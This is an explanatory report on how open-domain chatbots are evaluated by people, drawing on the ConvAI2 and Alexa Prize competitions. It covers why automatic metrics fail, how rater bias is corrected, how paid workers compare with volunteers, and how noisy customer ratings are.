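# Human evaluation of open-domain chatbots: what ConvAI2 and the Alexa Prize show about cost, rater effort and discarded conversations

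## Why chatbots are rated by talking to them

An open-domain chatbot is a computer program that converses with people on any subject and has no fixed task to complete. Developers of a program that books restaurant tables can count how often customers get the table they asked for, but small talk has no outcome that is as easy to count. A casual conversation is good if the people having it enjoy it, so researchers who want to know which of several chatbots is best have mostly asked people. The most direct way of asking is live evaluation, in which a person converses with the chatbot and then rates the conversation.

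Two competitions had people rate chatbots by talking to them on a large scale: ConvAI2, which academic and industry researchers ran in 2018, and the Alexa Prize, which Amazon opened to the public in 2017. The method is laborious, and the main reason to use it is that the easier alternatives work badly.

### No answer key

A computer can't mark a conversation the way it marks a quiz, because there is no single right reply to check against. Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018), in *Conversational AI*, Amazon's account of the first Alexa Prize, give the example of a user who asks what the chatbot thinks of Barack Obama. That question has hundreds of reasonable answers, and good ones can contradict each other. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, imagine one friend suggesting a film. The other might refuse and ask to do something active, or might agree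 and mention a new film about Turing. Both replies are fine, but they have no words in common.

Automatic metrics usually score a chatbot by comparing its reply with the one a human gave at the same point in a recorded conversation. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, counts the short runs of words the two replies share. If the human in the recording turned down the film, the cheerful reply about Turing scores 0.

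Liu and colleagues tested how well such automatic scores match human opinion. They showed 25 volunteers from a computer science department 20 conversation excerpts from Twitter, each with five candidate replies, and asked them to rate each reply from 1 to 5. They did the same with technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system. On Twitter, the best automatic score had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On Ubuntu, no score had a correlation significantly different from zero. When the researchers split the volunteers at random into two groups, the two groups' ratings had a correlation of about 0.95. People therefore largely agreed on which replies were good, but the automatic scores reflected little of that agreement.

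ConvAI2 produced a more embarrassing case. One of its automatic scores was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the chatbot's words that occur in the human reply) and recall (the share of the human reply's words that occur in the chatbot's):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

During the automatic round, the organisers discovered that a program that always replied "i am you to do and your is like" would score 19.6 out of 100. The best of the 23 entrants, a team called Hugging Face, scored 19.5. The organisers had made up the reply by picking several frequent words from the training conversations (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019, *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*).

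Nonsense can score well because F1 measures only the words a reply shares with the human's answer. In a sample conversation from the data behind the competition, one speaker asks whether the other watches *Game of Thrones*, and the other answers "No, I do not have much time for TV." That answer and the fixed reply each have nine words and share two, "i" and "do", so precision and recall are both 2/9 and F1 is about 22 out of 100. The reply "Yes, every Sunday" would make sense but score 0, because it shares no words with the human's answer.

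Automatic scores are still useful. The organisers needed them to cut 23 entrants down to a number that people could test, and they argue that any of their scores can distinguish a trained program from an untrained one. They doubt that the scores can rank programs that are all fairly good, and the results support that doubt. ADAPT Centre, which had the second-highest F1, came last of the six entrants that human raters judged. Hugging Face, which led on every automatic measure, came second. Another option is to train a program to imitate human raters, but Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that this is no easier than building a good chatbot.

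### Ways of asking people

Turning to human raters settles less than it seems to, because there are many ways to ask them, and the answers differ.

A rater can judge a single reply or a whole conversation. Single replies are quick to judge, but some of the worst faults of chatbots appear only across several. Dinan and colleagues found a chatbot that wrote "i love running" and then "i'm not very athletic", either of which would be acceptable on its own. Other chatbots asked for information the person had just given them. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that combines the two, in which the person holds a whole conversation and marks each reply as it arrives. This directs attention to small differences, but a conversation can still be better or worse than its replies judged one by one.

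The rater may also be someone who only reads the conversation. Such external rating is cheaper, and most research used it at the end of the 2010s. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) surveyed 20 papers on open-domain chatbots from 2018 onwards. In 16 of them, external raters read an excerpt that ended in one reply from the chatbot. Only 2 had people talk to the chatbot and then rate it.

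Finch and Choi think chatbot evaluations rely too little on ratings from the people who took part in the conversations. They argue that if small talk succeeds by satisfying the participant, then the participant can report whether it succeeded, while an outside reader can only guess. To test this, one of them rated 100 conversations between Alexa Prize users and their own team's chatbot. The users had already rated these from 1 to 5, and the sample included 20 conversations at each score. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.13. Grouping the ratings into just "low" and "high" raised it only to 0.22. The expert was harsher, giving three conversations the top score compared with the users' 20. The test involved only one expert and one chatbot, and a low kappa doesn't show whose ratings were better. But the result counts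 against using external ratings as a cheap substitute for the participant's own.

Raters can give a number on a rating scale, say from 1 to 5, or make a pairwise comparison, choosing the better of two chatbots or conversations. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues for comparison because a number is meaningful only if the rater applies the same standard in every conversation, which a choice between two doesn't require. Smith and colleagues add that the first chatbot a rater meets can affect the scores for later ones, and that the pool of raters changes over time, so researchers often have to retest old chatbots alongside a new one.

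Comparing chatbots in pairs has its own drawbacks. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n chatbots, so six chatbots make 15 pairs and twenty make 190. A dull chatbot can also win every comparison if the others are duller.

According to *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019), the two most common methods at the time were comparing two single replies and having raters score a whole conversation they had held with the chatbot. Comparing replies is cheaper and isn't affected by how generously a rater tends to score, but scoring a whole conversation covers more of the exchange. ConvAI2 and the Alexa Prize both relied on whole-conversation scores.

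Smith and colleagues tried five methods with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and found that none was best overall. Comparing chatbots reply by reply worked well when they differed clearly in how well their replies fitted the context, as happens when they have different training data. Comparing whole conversations was better for detecting differences that emerge over several turns, such as a habit of writing long replies. Plain scores worked well when the chatbots were similar and differed mainly in size.

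Researchers who use the same method may still ask about different qualities. Finch and Choi counted 21 differently named qualities in the human evaluations they surveyed, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. Nine papers had people rate "fluency", but they used four different scales, the shortest from 0 to 2 and the longest from 1 to 10, so a reader cannot tell which chatbot is more fluent by comparing these results.

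### Reliability and validity

Reliability and validity both help in judging any of these methods. A method is reliable if repeating it would give the same result, and valid if the result measures what matters. Specialists in educational testing have long worked with both ideas, and *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds on their theory to assess the measures that researchers use for language-generating programs.

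A method can be reliable without being valid, and F1 is an example. The fixed reply will score 19.6 every time on the same test conversations, but that score is useless for predicting whether people would enjoy talking to the program. Human ratings can have a milder form of the same problem. Liu and colleagues' volunteers were highly consistent as a group, but they all came from one department, and they judged whether a single reply suited its context. Their agreement is good evidence about the fit of a reply, but much weaker evidence about whether the general public would like a ten-minute chat.

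Conversely, a question can be directly relevant but get inconsistent answers. "Did you enjoy that conversation?" is close to what the developer of a social chatbot wants to know. But one user may be in a bad mood, another may have expected human-level wit, and a third may be delighted that the machine talks at all, so a single rating may depend more on the user than on the chatbot.

Collecting more ratings reduces some of this error. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent ratings has a standard deviation of σ/√n. If σ is one point, the average of 100 ratings is typically off by about 0.1, and the average of 400 by about 0.05. So a system-level ranking, which orders chatbots by their average score over many conversations, can be reliable even though no single rating is. But the formula covers only random error. If the ratings are all biased in the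 same direction, because of who chose to give them or which conversations the researchers kept, collecting more will make the average more precise without removing the bias.

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) complain that human judgements of chatbots are notoriously variable, and that few studies compare the methods for collecting them or assess whether those methods are valid.

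### The two competitions

ConvAI2, the second Conversational Intelligence Challenge, ran from April to December 2018 as part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Its organisers came from Facebook AI Research, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, Microsoft Research and three North American universities. In each typed conversation, a person and a chatbot each received a short invented profile ("I have four children") and tried to get to know each other. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and unpaid members of the public on Facebook Messenger and Telegram rated the finalists. The winner received a modest prize of $20,000 to spend on collecting more data through Mechanical Turk. The organisers also wanted to create a standard test, with public data and code, that other researchers could reuse.

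The Alexa Prize was larger. Amazon announced it in September 2016 as a $2.5 million contest for university teams, and from May 2017 any customer in the United States with an Alexa device could say "Alexa, let's chat" and talk aloud with one of the competing chatbots. Customers knew they were talking to a machine and could rate it from one to five stars afterwards. *Amazon Launches $2.5 Million AI Contest for College Students* (Ravipati, 2016) reported a prize of $500,000 for the best team, and another $1 million for its university if the chatbot could keep up a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) gives the full target as 20 minutes and a rating of at least 4 out of 5. The first winner, from the University of Washington, averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds and a rating of 3.17 in the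 finals.

The target remained ambitious in the fifth edition of Amazon's university contest. According to Amazon's report *Advancing open domain dialog*, the highest seven-day average rating any chatbot had reached by the end of the last feedback phase was 3.50. *UCSB and Stanford Win Top Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge 5 Awards* (2023) reports that the University of California, Santa Barbara took first place. The contest has since changed subject. The Czech Technical University, which had entered every edition since 2017, describes the 2025 challenge as one about secure AI-assisted programming (CTU, 2025).

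Both competitions chose live evaluation because it comes closest to real use. A person who changes the subject, misunderstands or gets bored tests a chatbot in ways that a fixed excerpt cannot. But people have to be found and often paid, and Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) object in *Spot The Bot* that conversing and judging at once is also hard mental work, which often leads to poor conversations. In ConvAI2, one volunteer typed little except "Bye" and gave the chatbot 5 out of 5, while a sensible exchange about dogs earned a 4. The organisers found many senseless, offensive or off-task conversations from volunteers and had little means of filtering them out, so they excluded the volunteers' ratings from the result. *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) notes that rating was optional in the Alexa Prize and only some customers did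 it.

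## Recruiting paid workers and volunteers: ConvAI2

The first Conversational Intelligence Challenge, in 2017, relied on volunteers, who discussed a paragraph from Wikipedia with a chatbot. Many found this boring, partly because the paragraphs were full of names and numbers. For ConvAI2, in 2018, the organisers replaced the paragraphs with small talk between invented characters. They gave entrants a large set of training conversations at the start, and they hired paid raters as well as appealing for volunteers. The 2017 volunteers had scored each conversation for quality, breadth and engagement, but the three scores were strongly correlated, so the ConvAI2 raters gave only one.

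### From 23 entrants to six

The organisers chose the finalists by F1 and two other automatic scores. Perplexity measures how badly a program predicts the words of a real human reply:

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) × Σ log p(wᵢ))

Here m is the number of words and p(wᵢ) is the probability the program gave to the i-th word. A perplexity of 16 means the program's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely words, so lower is better. Hits@1 is the percentage of cases in which the program picks the human's actual reply out of 20 candidates, and random guessing would score 5%.

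The top three teams on each of the three measures advanced to the human evaluation. Hugging Face took three of the nine places, so seven teams qualified. One of these, High Five, chose not to take part, which left six.

*Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) criticises this kind of filtering because, if automatic scores are a poor substitute for human opinion, they may eliminate the chatbot that people would have liked best. ConvAI2's results suggest that this nearly happened. Lost in Conversation, the eventual winner, qualified only because it had the third-best F1. On hits@1, it came eighth of the 12 entrants with a score.

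The organisers' own example program, published as a baseline for entrants to beat, is even better evidence. They had people rate it along with the finalists, and it tied for third place. It would have missed the cut as an entrant, because it was fourth on hits@1 and near the bottom on F1. No paid worker rated the 16 rejected entrants, so nobody knows whether any of them would have done as well.

### The paid conversations

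For the deciding round, Dinan and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each chat, the worker and the chatbot received different invented profiles, or personas, and neither saw the other's. The profiles were new, so no chatbot could have trained on them.

The software ended each conversation after 4, 5 or 6 turns, chosen at random. The worker answered the question "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4. The worker then saw two profiles, the chatbot's and a random one, and guessed which was the chatbot's. The organisers collected 100 evaluations of each chatbot. For comparison, they also had workers rate conversations with other people.

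Asking a single question was simpler than the original plan, in which workers would score fluency, consistency and engagingness separately, each from 1 to 5, according to the competition's web page, ConvAI's *SCAI workshop @ EMNLP 2020*. In the later version of their report, Dinan and colleagues defend the single question as standard practice. They don't explain the four-point scale, but one of the organisers, Alexander Miller, had used the same scale in another study that year. In that study, *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, Kulikov and Miller (2018) chose four points to avoid a middle "catch-all" answer, so that a rater with no strong opinion has to lean one way.

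| Conversation partner | Enjoyment (1–4) | Persona identified | Hits@1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | 3.11 | 90% | 17.1 | 17.77 |
| Hugging Face | 2.68 | 98% | 80.7 | 19.5 |
| Little Baby | 2.44 | 79% | 64.8 | – |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 2.33 | 93% | 13.8 | 16.91 |
| Happy Minions | 1.92 | 46% | – | 16.01 |
| ADAPT Centre | 1.60 | 93% | – | 18.39 |
| Organisers' baseline | 2.44 | 76% | 55.2 | 11.9 |
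| Another person | 3.48 | 96% | – | – |

Lost in Conversation won by 0.43 points, and its score was closer to the human score than to Hugging Face's. Three of the six finalists scored below the free baseline, and Little Baby tied with it.

The persona test did not measure conversation quality. Workers identified the persona of ADAPT Centre's chatbot 93% of the time but enjoyed its conversation least. Some chatbots repeated their profile sentences almost word for word, which makes the persona easy to identify but the conversation tedious. Ji and colleagues later had workers rate five chatbots with personas and the same five without, and found that the personas did not improve the conversations as expected.

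Sedoc, Ippolito and colleagues (2019), in *ChatEval*, doubt that scores like these can separate chatbots and argue that direct comparisons do it better. They cite earlier research on ConvAI2's training data, in which nearly all the chatbots scored within one standard deviation of each other. Chatbots that close can still be told apart, because averages of many ratings vary far less than single ratings do. In the middle of ConvAI2's table, 2.44 and 2.33 are too close for 100 ratings each to separate reliably, so the objection has some force there, but it has little against the 1.5-point gap between first and last.

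### Correcting for harsh and lenient raters

A chatbot's average score can also mislead if its raters happen to be generous. Kulikov and Miller plotted the scores that different workers gave the same chatbot, and some workers' averages were clearly higher than others'. They proposed a statistical correction, which ConvAI2's organisers adopted.

The correction treats each rating as the sum of the chatbot's quality, the rater's bias and random noise:

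Sᵢⱼ ~ Normal(Mᵢ + Bⱼ, 1)

Sᵢⱼ is the score that rater j gave chatbot i, Mᵢ is the chatbot's underlying score, and Bⱼ is the rater's bias, which is negative for a harsh rater. Only the ratings are known, so the method uses Bayesian inference, which starts with prior assumptions about M and B and updates them with the ratings. It assumes that a chatbot's underlying score is centred on a value equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 4, and that a rater's bias comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A computer then finds the values of M and B that best fit all the ratings together, and how uncertain those values are.

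A simplified case shows how it behaves. Suppose the chatbots' underlying scores were already known, and a worker rated n conversations at an average of d points below them. The estimate of that worker's bias would be

B = −d × n / (n + 1)

If a worker rates one conversation a point too low, the method attributes half a point to the worker's harshness and half to chance. If the worker rates six conversations a point too low, it attributes about 0.86 of a point to harshness. A single rating therefore provides very little evidence of how harsh a worker is.

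Kulikov and Miller tested the correction on three versions of one trained program, each with a different way of choosing words. Workers held about 50 conversations with each version and about 50 with other people. The simplest version, which always picks the most likely next word, came last both before and after the correction. The correction reversed the order of the other two, lowering one from 2.80 to 2.67 and raising the other from 2.67 to 2.70, with an uncertainty of about a quarter of a point on each. These two were probably tied all along, although the raw scores made one look better.

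Correcting for how harsh each rater was didn't change the ranking in ConvAI2, and the published scores are the corrected ones. Lost in Conversation therefore probably didn't win because it happened to get lenient raters. But the correction assumes that a harsh rater is equally harsh to every chatbot, so it can't account for a worker who is generally lenient but hates being asked a lot of questions.

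### Why the leader on automatic scores lost

Hugging Face had won every automatic measure by a wide margin, so the organisers wanted to know why people preferred Lost in Conversation. They began by checking the ratings. Two annotators from their own team rated a random sample of the two chatbots' conversations from 1 to 4, without knowing which chatbot had produced each one.

On this sample, the Mechanical Turk workers gave Lost in Conversation an average of 3.29 and Hugging Face 2.80. One annotator gave them 2.78 and 2.47, and the other gave 2.71 and 2.00. All three sets of ratings favoured Lost in Conversation, although they differed on how good either chatbot was. (The later version of Dinan and colleagues' report describes the second annotator as more lenient, but that annotator's averages were lower.) The organisers suggest that the workers may have been generous because they were paid.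 If they were equally generous to every chatbot, the ranking would be unaffected.

The annotators read conversations that the workers had held, so the re-rating shows only that different judges would have agreed about those conversations. A different group of people might have talked to the chatbots differently and got better or worse replies.

Repetition and rare words didn't explain the result either. 97% of the replies from Hugging Face's chatbot were unique, compared with 86% of the winner's. It also used rare words slightly more often, which the organisers had expected people to find interesting. But in their comments, annotators commonly complained that it "asked too many questions".

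The conversation logs supported them. Hugging Face's chatbot began a reply with "who", "what", "when", "where", "why" or "how" 107 times in its 100 conversations, while humans did so 12 times. If each conversation had about five replies, that is roughly one reply in five for the chatbot and one in 40 for humans.

Automatic scores miss this fault because the program only has to predict or choose the next line in a conversation between two other people. "What do you do for a living?" is a reasonable next line at many points in small talk, so a program that favours questions can score well. In a live conversation, the same program's questions accumulate and spoil the exchange, but the automatic test never includes the program's own earlier lines.

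The organisers call their explanation tentative, and they had only compared two finished chatbots that differed in many other ways. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues went further and built chatbots whose habits they could adjust. To control how often a chatbot asked questions, they sorted training replies into 11 groups, in which 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the replies contained a question mark, and trained the program with the group's number attached. Setting the number to 3 made the program ask a question in about 30% of its replies, but the program still determined which ones.

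The researchers also adjusted how much the chatbot repeated itself and how specific its replies were. People found the chatbot significantly more engaging with all three tuned than with none. The best version matched Lost in Conversation, which had far more training data. This is good evidence that people care about the balance of a whole conversation. But the adjustments were made together, so the improvement doesn't show how much asking questions hurt Hugging Face's result.

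### Three groups of raters

Paid workers on Mechanical Turk and on Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform then owned by the Russian technology company Yandex, talked to ConvAI2's chatbots, as did volunteers on Messenger and Telegram. The organisers had planned to award the grand prize on a weighted average of the Mechanical Turk and volunteer ratings, but they rejected the volunteer results, so the winner depended on 600 paid conversations on Mechanical Turk.

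| | Mechanical Turk | Toloka | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conversations | 100 per chatbot | 3,197 | 1,209 |
| Length | 4–6 turns | 21.4 messages on average | 24.0 messages on average |
| Words per human message | 10–12 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Rating scale | 1–4 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| Average score for chatbots | 1.60 to 3.11, by chatbot | 2.70 | 2.76 |

Payment made the biggest difference to speed. Many of the Toloka conversations came from a hackathon in Moscow in July 2018, where teams spent the days improving their chatbots using workers' ratings. Toloka reports that 200 workers rated 1,800 conversations in four days. The workers had to pass an English test, and a separate group read the conversations to catch workers who weren't trying. The volunteer chat opened on 10 July, just after the hackathon. In mid-November the organisers were still appealing for volunteers, saying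 that even two or three conversations would help.

Toloka also says that its workers gave more reliable results than volunteers could. The company sells this service, so its claim needs support from other sources, and the organisers' figures provide only some. Toloka workers wrote slightly longer messages than volunteers, and a larger share of their conversations lasted more than three turns. Mechanical Turk workers wrote about twice as much per message as either group. They may have made more effort, but they also used a web page built for the task, while the others used messaging apps, where people tend to be brief.

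It is harder to tell whether paid workers give higher scores. The organisers wrote in the abstract of their paper on the Toloka and volunteer conversations that paid workers had better conversations and scored the chatbots higher. But in a table they published in 2020, the Toloka average is slightly lower than the volunteer average (2.70 against 2.76). They don't explain the discrepancy. Dinan and colleagues also report that Mechanical Turk workers tended to rate chatbots higher than volunteers did, but one group scored out of 4 and the other out of 5, and there is no reliable way to convert between the two scales.

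Even the comparison between Toloka workers and volunteers may not isolate the effect of pay. The organisers describe the two set-ups as identical except for pay, but the hackathon teams were still changing their chatbots every day, and Toloka's examples from the first day include many irrelevant or repeated replies. If the workers met worse versions than the volunteers did later, their average would be lower even if they were more generous raters. A difference of 0.06 is too small to show which group rated more generously.

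Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for conv_ai_2* describes a public copy of 3,495 human-to-chatbot conversations, which records missing ratings as −1. If those values are not removed, the chatbots' average rating will be too low.

Paid workers and volunteers differed most clearly in how often they came back. About 100 Toloka workers held ten or more conversations each, while only about ten volunteers held more than two. The organisers took this as a sign that the task wasn't interesting enough to do repeatedly for free, even though they had chosen small talk to make it more engaging.

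People who held only one or two conversations tended to rate the chatbots lower. The organisers suspect that newcomers expect too much, are disappointed, and become more realistic with practice. They suggest giving new raters a training period and counting only the scores of people who return. But the same pattern would appear if nobody's standards changed and the people who disliked the chatbots left. In that case, counting only those who return would exclude the least satisfied users and make every chatbot look better than it is. Comparing the first scores of people who stayed with those of people who left would help distinguish the two explanations.

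Repeated ratings are nonetheless valuable, and payment is the most dependable way to get them. Ji and colleagues had each Mechanical Turk worker talk to five real chatbots and one deliberately bad one, whose replies were random and partly scrambled. They kept only workers who rated the bad one significantly lower. To make harsh and lenient raters count alike, they adjusted each remaining worker's scores by subtracting that worker's average and dividing by the standard deviation. In two runs with about 250 workers each, 70% and 56% passed. The ten chatbots' average scores correlated at 0.969 between the runs. A high correlation is easier to get when some chatbots are much worse than others, but this is still strong evidence that paid workers can produce a repeatable ranking. The method would be hard to use with volunteers because few would stay for six conversations.

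Paid workers can't easily supply a natural reason to talk. They follow instructions, play a character and stop when the software tells them to. Volunteers choose to take part, and the organisers valued them for being curious about what a chatbot can do and for testing it in ways closer to ordinary use. The organisers therefore still wanted future competitions to rely more on volunteers.

Some faults also take longer to notice than a paid task allows. Dinan and colleagues warn that Lost in Conversation's reuse of replies could tire people who talked to it regularly, but they think it did no harm in conversations of 4 to 6 turns. Regular users would be best placed to test this, but ConvAI2's volunteers included hardly any.

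## Recruiting a product's customers: the Alexa Prize

ConvAI2's organisers had to pay people to talk or wait for volunteers. Amazon already had customers with Alexa devices at home, and they could start a conversation by speaking to the device. From the public launch on 8 May 2017 to early November, customers talked to the competing chatbots for over 40,000 hours. At an average of about two and a half minutes each, that is nearly a million conversations. ConvAI2's final result was based on 600. But nobody paid or screened Amazon's customers, and they could leave whenever they liked.

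### From "let's chat" to a star rating

A customer who said "Alexa, let's chat" first heard a short message. At the 2017 launch, it explained that universities around the world were creating the chatbots and ended with "When you're done chatting, say stop." The software then chose one of 15 chatbots at random. All of them opened with the same greeting and stayed anonymous, because Ram and colleagues wanted ratings that didn't depend on which university had built the chatbot.

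Amazon's speech recognition turned the customer's words into text, the university team's program wrote a reply, and Amazon's software read it aloud. The customer's rating therefore reflected Amazon's technology as well as the team's, although every team used the same speech recognition.

After the customer said "stop", Alexa asked for a rating of one to five stars and invited spoken comments. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) gives the question as "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?", where "socialbot" is Amazon's word for an open-domain chatbot. The question is about returning, and a customer might enjoy one conversation for its novelty without wanting another.

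Amazon had planned to accept only whole-number ratings, but many customers said things like "three and a half", so it added support for fractions. It also tuned its speech recognition for ratings. In the semifinals, when the scores determined who advanced, people transcribed every rating to check it.

The chatbots varied greatly in quality during the early months, so Amazon sent more customers to those with better ratings, while giving every team enough conversations to learn from. It also removed chatbots that stopped responding properly and kept them offline for at least six hours. Because the better chatbots held more conversations, an average rating over all conversations from that period overstates the quality of the chatbots as a group. In the semifinals, from 1 July to 15 August, every chatbot received equal traffic.

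These controls couldn't stop teams from pursuing ratings. The average conversation length jumped at the end of the 2017 semifinals and again in late September. Khatri and colleagues attribute both jumps to teams adding games and quizzes to get higher ratings and longer conversations. Amazon told the teams to remove the games and quizzes, and banned them in 2018.

### Choosing the winner

Two of the three finalists in 2017 qualified on customer ratings. Amazon chose the third using statistics from the semifinals, a review of the teams' technical papers, and conversations that over a thousand of its employees had held with the chatbots.

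Judges, not customers, chose the winner in the 2018 finals, which Amazon held behind closed doors in Seattle. In each conversation, one person talked to a chatbot while three judges followed along. Each judge independently indicated when the conversation should end, based on how coherent and engaging it was. Once two of the three had done so, the clock stopped and the judges rated the conversation in stars. Several speakers each had several conversations with every finalist.

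This is closer to external rating than to live evaluation, because the judges took no part in the conversation they scored. The length of a conversation also means something different, because a customer's conversation ends when the customer gets bored or is interrupted, while one in the finals ended when a second judge had heard enough. Ram and colleagues don't describe how the 2017 finals worked, but the gap in length was already large that year. The winner's conversations averaged over ten minutes in the finals, while the median conversation between a customer and a finalist lasted 1 minute 53 seconds.

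### What a single rating is worth

Customers rated fewer than half of the conversations in 2017, according to *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018). The three worked at Heriot-Watt University, whose chatbot reached the finals, and their own data contained over 200,000 conversations, about half of them rated. Their rounded totals imply that rated conversations averaged roughly 30 turns and unrated ones roughly 20, so customers who gave scores probably had rather different conversations from those who didn't.

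Unrated conversations in the Alexa Prize don't count as discarded, because the customers never gave a rating. ConvAI2's organisers, by contrast, received ratings from volunteers and decided not to use them. Amazon's reports on the 2017, 2018, 2019–20 and 2023 editions give no discard rate for the competition as a whole. One team, Shalyminov and colleagues, dropped about 14% of their data before training a program on the rest. They removed conversations of fewer than three turns, which often began when someone set off the chatbot by accident, and the longest 5%, in some of which the user kept repeating the same thing. This filtering had no bearing on the competition's ranking.

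The ratings that customers did give were noisy. The Heriot-Watt team found clearly bad conversations with good scores, and good ones with bad scores. Across the team's conversations, rating had a correlation of only 0.11 with length, and the same correlation with the number of times the user said something like "that was interesting".

The team thought conversation length might be a better measure of quality, because it correlated with the amount of praise (0.67). But length also correlated with the number of negative remarks (0.49). Users have more chances to make either kind of remark in a long conversation, so much of the 0.67 correlation may have nothing to do with quality.

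Venkatesh and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.5 stars across the ratings, which is large for a 1-to-5 scale. They also describe agreement between users as "quite low" but give no figure. One user might give a chatbot five stars for being funny, while another finds it ignorant.

Experience also affected the scores, but in the opposite direction from ConvAI2, where people with only one or two conversations tended to rate more harshly. Alexa customers who had talked to the same chatbot at least twice gave an average rating of 2.8, compared with 3.0 for all customers. They had chosen to come back, so they probably weren't the most dissatisfied customers at the start. Perhaps the novelty had worn off. The two competitions don't support a general rule that practice makes raters more generous.

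### Why the averages agreed anyway

Amazon employees also talked to the same 15 chatbots, again unnamed and assigned at random, and rated how coherent and engaging the conversation was. Their scores were 20% lower on average than the customers', but the two groups ranked the chatbots in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.93.

Venkatesh and colleagues report the same correlation and the same 20% gap for a group they describe as over 2,000 recruited Alexa users, who rated over 10,000 conversations. Because the figures match, the two papers may describe some of the same people, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect this group gave lower scores because its members were looking specifically at how engaging the chatbot was.

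As with ConvAI2's generous workers, a gap that is the same for every chatbot doesn't affect the ranking.

Averages can agree this closely even when single ratings are unreliable, because random error shrinks as ratings accumulate. Suppose the chatbots' true average ratings have a standard deviation of s, and different customers' ratings of the same chatbot have a standard deviation of σ. If two groups each give every chatbot n ratings, the expected correlation between the groups' averages is about

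r = s² / (s² + σ²/n)

If σ is 1.5 and s is, for illustration, 0.3, then r is about 0.04 with one rating per chatbot in each group, so two customers' scores would be almost uncorrelated. With 700 ratings per chatbot, about what 10,000 conversations would provide, r is about 0.97.

The same reasoning explains why Shalyminov and colleagues found almost no relation between length and rating, while Venkatesh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81. Shalyminov and colleagues compared single conversations with one chatbot, whereas Venkatesh and colleagues compared the averages of different chatbots. Chatbots whose conversations typically lasted longer also got better average ratings.

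Even with a correlation of 0.93, the two groups could disagree about which chatbots should advance. If it is a rank correlation, as Ram and colleagues' wording suggests, a typical chatbot's position differed by one or two places between the two lists. A difference that small hardly matters for separating the best third of the field from the worst, but it could easily change which chatbot gets the last spot in the final. The two groups could also share a bias, since both consisted of people talking to an Alexa device. Their agreement doesn't show that other people would have liked the same chatbots.

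### Combined scores and predicted ratings

Star ratings also hide differences that raters notice. In five small studies, Venkatesh and colleagues had users rate conversations with three chatbots. Users often gave several chatbots the same score, yet had a clear order of preference among them.

The researchers therefore looked for other measures and checked how well each matched the customers' average ratings of the chatbots. The best was the response error rate, the share of replies that trained staff judged incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. Its correlation with the ratings was −0.88, so chatbots that made more errors got lower ratings. The average number of consecutive turns a chatbot stayed on one subject had a correlation of 0.73, and the size of its vocabulary had almost no correlation with the ratings.

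Venkatesh and colleagues then combined the measures into one score. In their worked example, they took the two chatbots with the best customer ratings as the standard. A chatbot earned a point on each of ten measures if it came within the margin of error of those two. The combined score correlated with customer ratings at 0.66, and they conclude that it can stand in for those ratings.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Three of the ten measures in the example were ratings, and ratings also determined which two chatbots served as the standard, so some correlation between the combined score and ratings was inevitable. The combined score also matched customer ratings less closely than the error rate alone did. The combined score might still help show a team where its chatbot is weak, which a star rating can't do.

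Predicting the rating of a single conversation was harder. Venkatesh and colleagues trained a program on about 60,000 rated conversations, using the words, the number of turns, the duration and the chatbot's response time. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.35 and had a typical error of 1.34 stars. Guessing the average every time would give an error of about 1.5 stars, so the program was only a little better.

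In 2018 Amazon tried judging each reply instead. Annotators marked whether each reply in about 15,000 conversations was comprehensible, on topic, interesting and so on, and Khatri and colleagues trained a program to imitate them. The program was right about whether a reply was interesting 83% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always answered "no", which would have been right 84% of the time because the annotators found only 16% of replies interesting. It did much better at spotting incorrect replies, with an accuracy of 93% when 44% of replies were incorrect.

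Noisy ratings can still be useful in bulk. Shalyminov and colleagues trained a program to choose between possible replies, using 500,000 examples from conversations with high or low ratings. Given a reply that a user had praised and a random one, it picked the praised reply 85% of the time. A second version, trained on conversation length instead of ratings, did so 82% of the time, and 87% with more training examples. The extra examples were easy to get because length can be measured even when the customer leaves no score. However, telling a good reply from a random one is a fairly easy test.

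*Advancing open domain dialog* describes two programs that Amazon was using by the fifth edition, in 2023. The first looked for remarks showing dissatisfaction, such as complaints that the chatbot had misunderstood or repeated itself. The second combined these signals with others, including the emotion in the user's voice, to predict the rating. It improved on an earlier version, but the report describes average customer ratings as potentially "very noisy".

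Amazon therefore added a sign test, which uses only customers who rated both of the chatbots being compared. Each customer counts as one vote for the chatbot they rated higher. If the two chatbots were equally good, the votes should split about evenly. Among 100 customers, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would then happen by chance about 6% of the time. As in other pairwise comparisons, it doesn't matter how harshly a customer rates.

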